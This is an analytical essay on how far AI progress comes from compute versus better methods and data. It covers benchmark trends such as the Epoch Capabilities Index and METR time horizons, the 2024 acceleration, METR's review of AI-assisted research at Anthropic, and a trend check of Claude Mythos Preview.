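Shared progress over the whole period had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute. The base-10 logarithm of 7.5 is 0.875, and 0.875 × 0.79 = 0.69, so by the same formula this progress doubles the odds and raises a score from 50 to 67 percent. The training compute of the top model grew about 5,000-fold, which multiplies the odds by more than 18 and raises a score from 50 to 95 percent.

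### Why compute dominates at the frontier

Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. They compared the best model in their first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best in their last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2 to 84.6 percent.

| Source | Change in log-odds | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 | 18 |
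| Shared progress | +0.7 | 2.0 |
| Company methods | +0.3 | 1.3 |
| Model-specific factors | −1.3 | 0.3 |
| Total (parts are rounded) | +2.5 | 13 |

Compute alone accounts for more than all of GPT-4.5's gain. The model-specific term is negative because GPT-4.5 did worse than the equation predicts for an OpenAI model with that much compute. On these figures, GPT-4.5 is strong evidence against the ideas claim.

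The exact share is much less certain than the table suggests, because OpenAI has never published GPT-4.5's training compute. The team took its figure of about 4 × 10²⁷ operations from a website that publishes estimates. Epoch AI puts the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶, an eighth of that. Epoch AI's evidence on GPT-4.5 is also indirect. Its estimate of OpenAI's spending assumes 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days, a range that spans an almost fivefold difference in total chip time.

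The value of β is uncertain too. It fell from 0.79 to 0.47 when Mertens and colleagues looked only at the 61 larger models from major developers. The next table applies both alternatives to the step from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5.

| Growth in compute | Log-odds per tenfold compute | Share of the gain from compute |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000-fold | 0.79 | 115 percent |
| 630-fold, if GPT-4.5 used as much as Grok 4 | 0.79 | 87 percent |
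| 5,000-fold | 0.47 | 68 percent |
| 630-fold | 0.47 | 51 percent |

Compute supplies at least half of the gain in every row, which is a weaker result than 80 to 90 percent. The team also repeated its analysis without the 16 models whose compute came from the website. The best remaining model, DeepSeek-V3, used about 79 times the compute of Llama 2, and compute accounted for about four-fifths of its gain.

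The choice of starting point also raises compute's estimated share. Llama 2 was the best early model in the data, but OpenAI had released the much stronger GPT-4 four months before it. In the roughly 1.6 years between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5, frontier training compute would have grown about 13-fold, not 5,000-fold, at Epoch AI's estimated rate of fivefold a year. If compute had grown 13-fold, the 7.5-fold gain from shared progress would make up about 44 percent of the two combined on a logarithmic scale.

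### Differences between companies and within them

Compute explains a large share of the variation in scores only among the best models. Across all 809 models, compute explains 32 percent of the variation, company methods explain 14 to 18 percent, and nearly half is specific to individual models.

Some companies seem to use compute far more efficiently than others. Microsoft got about 61 times as much out of each unit of compute as small developers did, while DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much. The estimates for the companies that usually lead are too imprecise to be of much use. OpenAI's central estimate is about 10 times, but the reported standard error implies a range from roughly 0.2 to more than 500 times.

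Models from the same company also differ greatly in how efficiently they use compute. After allowing for compute and release period, a model at the 90th percentile is 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th, and 186 times as efficient on a mathematics test. A company's name is therefore a poor guide to how efficient its next model will be. Someone looking at a single release could also mistake an unusually good training run for a new idea.

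Methods matter most for small models. In early 2023, the smallest model from a major developer to score at least 15 percent used about 50 times as much compute as the smallest model to reach that score later. Company methods and shared progress contributed about equally to this reduction.

Part of the apparent gain in efficiency may come from larger models. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities with 3 percent of the training compute. A formula that counts only the small model's own training would record this as a gain in efficiency, although it would have been impossible without the larger model.

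### Estimates that give methods about half the credit

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues separated compute from methods in another way. They measured how capability rises with compute within a family of models that one developer built with the same methods and data. They then credited methods with any gain at the frontier that growth in compute couldn't explain.

| Family used as the yardstick | Yearly gain in efficiency | 95 percent confidence interval |
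|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 5 times | 2 to 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 4 times | 1 to 10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 20 times | 7 to 50 |

The estimates differ fivefold even though all three model families come from Meta. Extra compute helped the LLaMA 3.1 models less than the other two families, so methods must account for more of the same progress at the frontier. The researchers don't know why this family differs. Their central estimate is a sixfold gain a year, with a range from no gain to 50-fold.

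At that central rate, better methods would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year even with fixed compute. The best models gained 0.55 units a year, so methods supplied a little over half of the gain. The fixed-compute gain could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, which would put the methods' share between about a fifth and nine-tenths.

Other estimates are similar. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates a gain of about 3.5 times a year from METR's time horizons. Tadepalli takes his 46 percent share for methods from their work and allows a range from 31 to 71 percent. The forecast *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* puts the share at 55 percent. These estimates use much of the same data about training compute, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

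Much higher figures usually measure how quickly later models catch up with an old level of performance. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute any model has needed to reach each level. In the LessWrong discussion of this estimate, its author accepted that later models are more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks, which would inflate the result.

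Comparing a single pair of models can also give an absurd rate of efficiency improvement. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If efficiency improved fivefold every month, it would improve about 240 million-fold in a year.

### Reasoning training as a test of one large idea

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, is a good test of the ideas claim because it improved greatly on its likely predecessor, GPT-4o, with probably less than 20 percent more training compute. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* converts that improvement into compute as follows:

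1. Fit a curve to the scores of OpenAI's ordinary models, showing how performance rises with training compute.
2. Find the point on the curve that matches o1's score.
3. Divide the compute at that point by the compute GPT-4o actually used.

The answer is about 9 on a test of graduate-level science questions. Other tests and models give results between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of about 10. The method assumes that each reasoning model is an ordinary model with extra training, but the companies haven't confirmed which models they started from.

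Only part of the benefit comes from the training. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, which let Epoch AI separate the effect of the training from that of the extended thinking. The two contributed about equally, so each was worth roughly a threefold increase in compute. Extended thinking also made the model's output 10 to 20 times as long, which the customer or the company has to pay for at every use.

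About a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no gain. Reasoning helped a lot in mathematics, where a program can check the answers, but barely helped in guessing where a photograph was taken.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a figure of about 6.5 ECI points for each unit of the natural logarithm of training compute, or 15 points for a tenfold increase. If reasoning is treated as equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute, it was worth about a year of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year. Frontier training compute takes about 17 months to grow that much. Reasoning was a very large step for one idea, but far smaller than all earlier progress combined.

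### Models released after March 2025

Mertens and colleagues' data end in March 2025 and leave out reasoning models, because nobody had good figures for how much compute these models use when answering. When the researchers added ten reasoning models as a check, compute was still the largest factor at the frontier, but it mattered less than in the main analysis.

Evidence from later models supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was better at many tasks. In its rough example, reasoning techniques could let OpenAI cut spending on pretraining (the main phase, in which a model learns to predict text) from $200 million to $20 million, keep spending $2 million on the training that follows, and get the same performance.

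Epoch AI adds that most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. One of them, OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, is 0.91 units above GPT-4 on Ho and colleagues' capability scale. By the relation they found in the LLaMA families, a threefold increase in compute adds about 0.18 units. Training compute would then explain at most about a fifth of the gain from GPT-4 to o3, whereas it would explain more than the whole gain from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5.

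Compute's share varies greatly between pairs of models. It may have risen again with GPT-6 Astra's very large training run, as Epoch AI expected. Reasoning training started at such a small scale that companies could expand it very quickly, but not for much more than a year.

No estimate yet gives a reliable average for this newer period. According to Epoch AI's review of the evidence, companies publish too little about the compute they use after pretraining. The review's guess is that efficiency now improves about tenfold a year, with a plausible range of twofold to 50-fold.

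### Better data as a separate source

A tenfold gain every year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. In its review, Epoch AI finds it hard to believe that algorithms alone could produce this gain, because the two models have fairly similar designs. Better training data could explain much of it.

Millidge (2025) argued for this view in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, and Patel and Han (September 2026) tested it in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han took one public collection of text and one published model recipe, which includes the network design and training procedure. They trained small models on different combinations of recipe and text, then compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

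| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Newer data only | 12.0 times |
| Newer model recipe only | 3.7 times |
| Both together | about 15 times |

Data contributed about two-thirds of the separate gains, measured on a logarithmic scale. The 2019 collection contained only web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collection drew on far more of the web, and its makers trained a program to select the text most likely to improve a model.

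Patel and Han describe the gains from data and recipes as mostly independent, because adding a data effect and a recipe effect explains 88 percent of the variation in test scores. But if the gains in compute were independent, their product would be 44 times, which is three times the measured total. Gains measured separately also overstated the total in the ablation experiments.

The result may not apply to frontier models. The largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, and Grok 4 used tens of millions of times more. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, because a large model has enough capacity to learn from mediocre text too. The result also depends on the choice of tests. Models trained on a 2020 collection that added scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions did worse than those trained on the 2019 one, perhaps because the benchmarks consist mostly of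 multiple-choice questions in ordinary English.

The equation in Mertens and colleagues' study has no term for data quality. More text counts as compute, and better text raises the shared, company or model-specific term. Some of a company's "secret sauce" could therefore be a better collection of text. Such improvements fit the cumulative view well, since they come from extensive collecting, filtering and testing by many people.

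### What regressions can't separate

Compute and methods have improved together, so their effects are hard to separate. Suppose a company doubles its compute and adds one new method at every release, and its score rises by 6 points each time. Compute could contribute 5 points and the method 1, or the other way round, and the scores would be the same.

Mertens and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing models trained with different amounts of compute in the same period. But they give each company a bonus that stays the same over time. If a company's methods improve while its compute grows, the estimated effect of compute can include part of that improvement.

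The opposite error is possible too, because companies also use compute to find new methods. Epoch AI estimates that only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into the final training runs of released models. Much of the rest went into experiments and generating data, which the equation leaves out.

Whitfill and colleagues model algorithmic progress as the result of such experiments. In their model, halving the growth of compute eventually halves the growth of time horizons, because new methods also arrive more slowly. When they allow for human researchers, the slowdown is about 45 percent instead of 50. They assume that experiments are the main bottleneck, so their results aren't evidence for that assumption.

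Finally, compute improves AI systems only through methods that somebody has already invented. β describes how much modern language models gain from compute, and the ablation experiments suggest that older designs would have gained much less. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that measured algorithmic progress may follow the growth of compute more than the passage of time.

Mertens and colleagues checked whether β had changed. Their estimate rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last, but the difference is well within the margin of error. If the rise is real, better methods produced part of the gain credited to compute.

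Patel and Han make a similar point about their own result. They think better model designs were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, by keeping them from becoming unstable, running out of memory or taking far too long. A regression attributes the benefit of those larger runs to compute. Much of the credit should go to the people who solved these problems, often at other companies and years before the newest product.

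## Progress measured across many AI models

A long series of dated scores is enough to test the trend claim, because it shows what level to expect from the next system. The test doesn't require working out how much of the progress came from compute and how much from methods.

Computer chess has one of the longest series of this kind. AI Impacts tracked the Swedish Chess Computer Association's rating of the best program at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018. It found no jump worth more than ten years of progress, and the 2007 jump was worth a little over five. Using one rating per year should make jumps look bigger, because it combines a year's improvements into one step. The record is therefore fairly strong evidence against sudden leaps in chess, though chess is only one narrow skill.

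### Jumps and changes of slope

A trend can break in two ways. A jump lifts one system above the trend line, and progress then continues at the old rate from the higher level. A change of slope makes all later progress faster, although no single system has to stand out. The table compares the two using an invented measure that had been rising by 10 points a year.

| Years since the change | Old trend | One jump of 10 points | Slope doubles |
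|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| 5 | 50 | 60 | 100 |

The jump puts the field permanently one year ahead of the old trend, while the steeper slope puts it five years ahead after five years, and that lead keeps growing. But if companies release a model every three months, each model on the steeper slope gains 5 points instead of the 2.5 expected at the old rate, so it arrives only three months early. AI Impacts compares each record with the one before it, so its method would find no discontinuity in the steeper slope.

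A sudden jump and a faster trend can happen together. In 1956 the Fairey Delta 2, a British research aircraft, put the airspeed record roughly 300 miles per hour above its trend, equal to 19 years of progress. The record then rose by 129 miles per hour a year instead of 16. Within three years, growth at that pace added more speed than the jump had. On land, the speed record began rising by 164 miles per hour a year instead of 1.8 soon after the first jet-propelled record car appeared, although the car itself did not put the record ten years ahead of its trend.

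### How Epoch AI builds its index

Epoch AI constructs the Epoch Capabilities Index and its trend line in four steps:

1. It collects the scores of many models on many benchmarks. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, counts 37 benchmarks, and Epoch AI has since added more.
2. It fits Ho and colleagues' S-shaped curves to those scores, which gives each model a single capability.
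3. Epoch AI rescales the results so that the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.
4. It keeps only the models that beat every earlier one, and fits a line to their scores and release dates.

The index can compare two models that share no benchmarks, as long as other models connect them. For example, a third model might share some easy benchmarks with an old model and some hard benchmarks with a new one. These links are weak in the early years. GPT-4 scores 125.8, but its confidence interval runs from 114.6 to 132.7, which is wider than the recent yearly gain of 14 points.

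The index covers only abilities that have benchmarks, and it can rise while a particular ability does not improve. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports little evidence that models learned from experience in a test where they repeatedly played a complex board game. The formula also leaves out the cost of running a model, so a company can raise a model's score by letting it think for longer.

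### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's method starts from tasks instead of existing benchmarks. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, set out how it works:

1. METR assembles tasks, mostly in software. The version they describe has 170, from small everyday jobs to research problems that take an expert about eight hours.
2. Skilled people do the tasks, and METR records or estimates how long each one takes them.
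3. Each model attempts the tasks.
4. For each model, METR fits a curve that shows how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.
5. METR then fits a straight line to the logarithms of the best models' horizons and their release dates.

The curve in step 4 is

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = eˣ / (1 + eˣ).

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time people need for the task, h is the model's horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the term in brackets is zero, so p is one half.

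Todd puts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 14 hours for a 50 percent success rate and one hour for 80 percent. (Cotra's figure for 50 percent was about 12 hours.) With natural logarithms, Todd's two figures imply a β of about 0.53 and the following success rates.

| Time people need | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 89 percent |
| 1 hour | 80 percent |
| 4 hours | 66 percent |
| 14 hours | 50 percent |
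| 30 hours | 40 percent |

The curve is so flat that a small improvement in the success rate raises the horizon a lot. If success on 14-hour tasks rose from 50 to 55 percent and β stayed the same, the horizon would rise to about 20 hours. The flatness also helps explain why the confidence intervals are so wide.

The name "time horizon" can be misleading. In a talk at the AI Engineer conference, METR's Joel Becker pointed out that it refers to how long people take to do a task, not how long the AI runs. Successful agents tend to do their work fairly early in a run. The measure also provides little information about tasks outside software or tasks whose results are hard to check.

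The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. In January 2026, METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, and its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 4 hours 50 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. The earlier figure appears in AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with METR's David Rein.

A bigger problem is that the test, whose longest task takes people about 30 hours, is nearly too easy to measure the best models. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that if 50 new 32-hour tasks were added, having two people attempt each one would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not including the cost of designing the tasks.

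### The acceleration of 2024

Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had grown about 90 percent faster since April 2024 than in the two years before. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up less, by 40 percent from October 2024. That increase would shorten a doubling time of seven months to five.

*METR Time Horizons*, which uses the revised tasks, reports a larger change, with growth of about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. On METR's logarithmic scale, the later slope is 2.1 times the earlier one. So even for one measure, this ratio ranges from 1.4 to 2.1, depending on the version of the test and where the earlier period ends.

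Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the acceleration more thoroughly. It fitted eight curves to each of four measures: the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combined mathematics score, and a score from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The curves included a single straight line, a pair of lines (one for reasoning models and one for the rest), and several that curved upwards, one of which reaches infinity at a specific date.

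A flexible curve can match past data well, so the researchers judged the curves by their forecasts. For the index, they first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and checked its predictions for the following six months. They then added the next model and repeated the process. They also dropped individual data points to see whether the ranking changed, but they call this an approximate check, not a formal statistical test.

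On three of the four measures, the pair of lines fit the data best. Reasoning models started above the old line and then improved two to three times as fast as other models, so the 2024 change was both a jump and an increase in slope. Several upward curves fit nearly as well, so the exact growth rate is uncertain. Epoch AI also warns that companies began using more reinforcement learning (training by reward) and more compute per answer at about the same time, so the reasoning technique may not explain all of the improvement.

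The April date looks odd, since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. The reason may be that a bent line without a gap can only account for a jump by bending early. With gains of 6 points a year before the bend and 14 after it, moving the bend from September back to April raises the later line by about 3.3 points. OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, scored 2.9 points more than the previous best, so a jump of about that size did occur.

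The choice of starting point also matters. Epoch AI's scores allow a rough check using only the first and last model in each period.

| Period | Points a year |
|---|---|
| GLaM (December 2021) to GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 7.9 |
| GPT-3.5 (March 2022) to GPT-4 Turbo | 4.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo to Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 16.6 |

Moving the start by three months changes the slope ratio from 2.1 to 4.0. A line fitted to many models is much more stable, but it still depends on a few early scores with wide error margins.

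The early period also includes an unusually long pause. GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year from March 2023, while the second-longest lead, held by o1, lasted a little over three months. GPT-4's long lead came mostly from slow progress afterwards rather than from an unusually large jump. It scored only 7 points more than GPT-3.5, which is dated twelve months earlier in Epoch AI's data, so it was close to the old trend. Claude 3 Opus, which overtook it in February 2024, scored less than one point more. Part of the later acceleration may therefore be a recovery from a slow year.

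### A fault that both measures could share

The index and the time horizon both show that progress sped up, but they are not independent evidence, because both depend heavily on programming or mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Companies deliberately train models on such problems, and much of the improvement in reasoning models comes from this training. Suppose general ability kept rising by 6 points a year, and practice on checkable problems added another 8 on the benchmarks. The index would rise by the observed 14 points, even though progress on everything else had not sped up.

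WeirdML gives this objection some support. It was the only measure in Epoch AI's comparison that showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fit it best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. But the series has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real change could easily fail to show up.

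Revenue can be used to check progress without relying on benchmarks. Todd estimates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. On a logarithmic scale, growth was a third faster in 2025 than in 2024. This is some evidence that the acceleration went beyond test scores. However, much of the acceleration in revenue came from Anthropic, which was growing faster than OpenAI and making up a growing share of the total. Revenue also depends on prices and the supply of chips, so it is a poor guide to the size of any particular advance.

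### Two technologies behind one curve

Ge and colleagues question whether the same data show exponential growth at all. They treat progress as the product of two technologies, base models and reasoning:

horizon = γ₁ · b · (1 + γ₂ · r).

Here b is the quality of the base model, r is the quality of its reasoning, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. For a model without reasoning, r is zero. Both b and r follow S-shaped curves over time, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. On this account, improvement in base models was already slowing when reasoning arrived, and gains in reasoning kept the total rising.

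An invented example makes the mechanism clearer. Each of three technologies eventually multiplies capability by 10, and each begins two years after the last.

| Year | Technology A | Technology B | Technology C | Total | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 1 | 1 | 3.2 | |
| 1 | 7.5 | 1.3 | 1 | 10 | 3.2 times |
| 2 | 10 | 3.2 | 1 | 32 | 3.2 times |
| 3 | 10 | 7.5 | 1.3 | 100 | 3.2 times |
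| 4 | 10 | 10 | 3.2 | 316 | 3.2 times |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 7.5 | 750 | 2.4 times |
| 6 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.3 times |

Until year 4, the total is a perfect exponential, so nobody could find a breakthrough in it, even though three technologies produced the growth. People who believe in gradual progress and people who believe in big ideas can both correctly cite this graph. They would disagree only about the future, because growth slows in year 5 unless a fourth technology arrives. The example also shows that progress can be very lumpy without being discontinuous.

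Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about a simpler model, in which capability is the product of several S-shaped curves with evenly spaced midpoints. Before the first midpoint, all the curves grow exponentially. Capability grows more slowly as each curve levels off, and eventually stops growing. On a logarithmic chart this product always bends downwards, so the theorem alone can't explain why progress sped up in 2024. The model with separate reasoning can explain the speed-up, because its second factor stays at 1 until reasoning models appear.

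The evidence that progress was about to level off is weak. On METR's data up to November 2025, a single S-shaped curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 204 for the two-technology model and 340 for METR's exponential. But Ge and colleagues measured these errors in time rather than the logarithm of time, so the newest models dominate the result. On METR's January figures, a 10 percent error in GPT-5's horizon would count about 3,700 times as much as a 10 percent error in GPT-4's. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not rigorous, partly because their model has more adjustable constants. They consider continued exponential growth plausible and say their aim is to show how fragile the forecasts are.

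Later results soon cast doubt on the single S-shaped curve. Such a curve reaches half its final height at its steepest point, which in this case was June 2025. The longest horizon METR had measured was about two hours in April 2025 and three and a half hours in August, which implies a ceiling of roughly four to seven hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same month as the paper, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, although the bottom of its confidence interval, 5.3 hours, is within that range.

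The two-technology model is harder to refute. It puts the midpoint of reasoning in June 2026, with slower growth afterwards unless something new arrives. If progress continues, its defenders can add a third technology. To make a testable prediction, they would have to specify in advance what counts as a new technology.

### Public models in 2026

Public models stayed close to the faster trend up to June 2026. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 on the index in November 2025, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 seven months later. That is a gain of about 15 points a year, close to the rate of 14 points a year since September 2024. The comparison is approximate, because Epoch AI added benchmarks between the two dates and each score has an error margin of several points.

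Time horizons are less informative about this period. The estimate for Opus 4.6 already had an upper limit of 66 hours, more than twice the length of the longest task. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, also reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Newer tests are meant to leave more room for scores to rise. In MirrorCode, which Epoch AI and METR developed, models work alone, sometimes for weeks, to rebuild existing programs from scratch. The best model scored 56 percent when the test was released in June.

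### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Public releases may also lag behind what companies have built. In November 2026 METR published an assessment based on internal data from Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked there for eleven weeks. The team held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

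METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times that rate.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which Todd thinks contains more programming and agent tasks.

| Analysis | Recent rate divided by earlier rate |
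|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95 percent confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The lower figure in the last row matters for generalising to the whole field. METR offers two explanations for it. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Anthropic catching up with its rivals could also explain part of the difference. In late 2025 its best model was 4 points behind Gemini 3 Pro on Epoch AI's index. If the field kept gaining 14 points a year and Anthropic closed that gap within a year, Anthropic would gain 18 points, or 1.3 times the normal rate, without any acceleration at the frontier.

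The internal models also help distinguish a jump from a change of slope. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with the same rate of progress before and after. He argues that the internal models rule this out because they continue along a steeper line. Including them also raised the estimated slope ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9.

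The public can check only part of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up its competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. The objection about checkable problems therefore applies here too.

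METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI helping with research, and thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. If progress is now twice as fast as before and the effects of the different causes add together, Anthropic would still be improving its models 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

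Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster researchers would have to work for AI to double the rate of progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The argument has three steps:

1. Progress comes from training compute and better methods. If each used to supply half and compute keeps growing at the old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). If methods used to supply two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3.
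2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of the work, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 needs 4 to 9 times as much work.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the required figure rises over time. Cotra's guess for today is about 10.

Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12, which agrees surprisingly well. But people are poor judges of such gains. Todd cites an earlier METR study in which software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI had sped them up. Soon after Mythos appeared, Todd thought AI assistance was multiplying the overall rate of progress by only about 1.2. Either the effect grew very quickly during 2026 or one of the estimates is wrong.

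METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

This faster rate is a change in slope, so it does not mean that any single model was a leap. It also complicates the claim about ideas, because if earlier models did much of the research behind the newest one, they and the people who built them should share the credit for its new ideas.

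## One product tested against its trend: Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, is a good test of the claim because its developer and several outsiders measured how far ahead it was. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a "striking leap" over Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. Anthropic thought the model was too good at attacking software to sell to the public, so it gave access only to partners that maintain important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing.

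### About five months ahead of Anthropic's own trend

Anthropic measured the gain with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. This version applies Epoch AI's statistical method to about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal to Anthropic. Only a few benchmarks and models link the public and internal data, so scores on Anthropic's index can't be compared with scores on the public one.

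The trend line runs through the eight models, up to Opus 4.6, that each set a new company record. It rises by 13.6 points a year. According to Anthropic's later system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos Preview is about 5.8 points above this line. Its lead is therefore

5.8 / 13.6 = 0.43 years, or about five months.

The model's score is uncertain because few benchmarks are hard enough for it. To estimate the error, Anthropic recalculated the index 100 times, each time with a random 80 percent of the benchmarks. In the June 2026 version, the 95 percent confidence interval for Mythos Preview runs from 156.2 to 162.8. That range equals half a year of progress on the old trend, so the true lead could be much smaller or larger than five months.

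### Why the slope ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3

Anthropic's system card emphasised a different number, the slope ratio. The company fitted a line with one bend to its record-setting models and divided the slope after the bend by the slope before it. It placed the bend at each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3.

With the bend at Opus 4.5, the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the bend at Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4. Moving the bend barely changes the earlier slope but more than doubles the later one.

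If the earlier models were exactly on the old line, the ratio would be

1 + lead / (old slope × time since the bend).

The lead is the same 5.8 points wherever the bend is, but a later bend spreads it over less time.

| Position of the bend | Time before Mythos Preview | Slope ratio by this formula |
|---|---|---|
| A year earlier | 12 months | 1.4 |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.4 months | 2.2 |
| Opus 4.6 | 2 months | 3.6 |

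Anthropic's ratios follow the same pattern but differ somewhat from these, because real models are scattered around the line and because the company used a slightly earlier version of the index. The highest ratio depends on two models released two months apart, so it is very sensitive to the announcement date. If Anthropic had announced the model a month later, the last ratio in the table would have been 2.4 instead of 3.6.

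In April, a single jump would have looked the same as a lasting acceleration. Anthropic acknowledged this and said it did not know whether the steeper slope would continue. It also recalculated the index as it would have stood at each past release, to check whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears. This was sensible, because there are no later results yet to show whether the newest point is an outlier.

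### Measured against all earlier gains

Testing whether Mythos Preview gained more than all earlier models combined requires a starting point. The first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is convenient because Anthropic fixes its score at 130. *How good is Mythos?*, a May 2026 essay on the blog Point Estimate, puts Opus 4.6 at about 152.5, based on Anthropic's April chart. Anthropic's models had therefore gained about 22.5 points in the twenty months before Mythos Preview.

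Mythos Preview then added about 8 points. The old trend would have added 2.3 points in two months, so the model scored 5.8 points above the trend. Its gain was a little over a third of the earlier total, and it would have needed a score above 175 to exceed that total. The claim that it gained more than all earlier steps combined is true only if the count starts after about July 2025.

To gain more than all earlier steps combined, a new model has to more than double the previous best time horizon. Cotra puts Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, so Mythos Preview would need more than 24. METR estimated Mythos Preview's horizon at "at least 16 hours". A horizon of exactly 16 hours would be only a third longer than Opus 4.6's and close to the trend, since at tenfold growth a year, 12 hours becomes about 18 in two months.

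METR's estimate is only a lower bound, however, because its test has few tasks this long. The baseline estimate for Opus 4.6 is also uncertain, with a confidence interval that starts at 5.3 hours. If that were its true horizon, 16 hours would be three times as long and the sum claim would hold. These data therefore neither confirm nor rule out the sum claim.

In one of Anthropic's research tests, the model has to speed up the training of a small language model. This test is more informative because its scores have no upper limit. Anthropic found that early results depended on which processor each run got, so it repeated the test on fixed hardware in June. Mythos Preview made training 61 times as fast, compared with 36 times for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best earlier model. The gain was large, but the result was well short of the 72 times needed to exceed all earlier progress.

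### Compared with other companies' models

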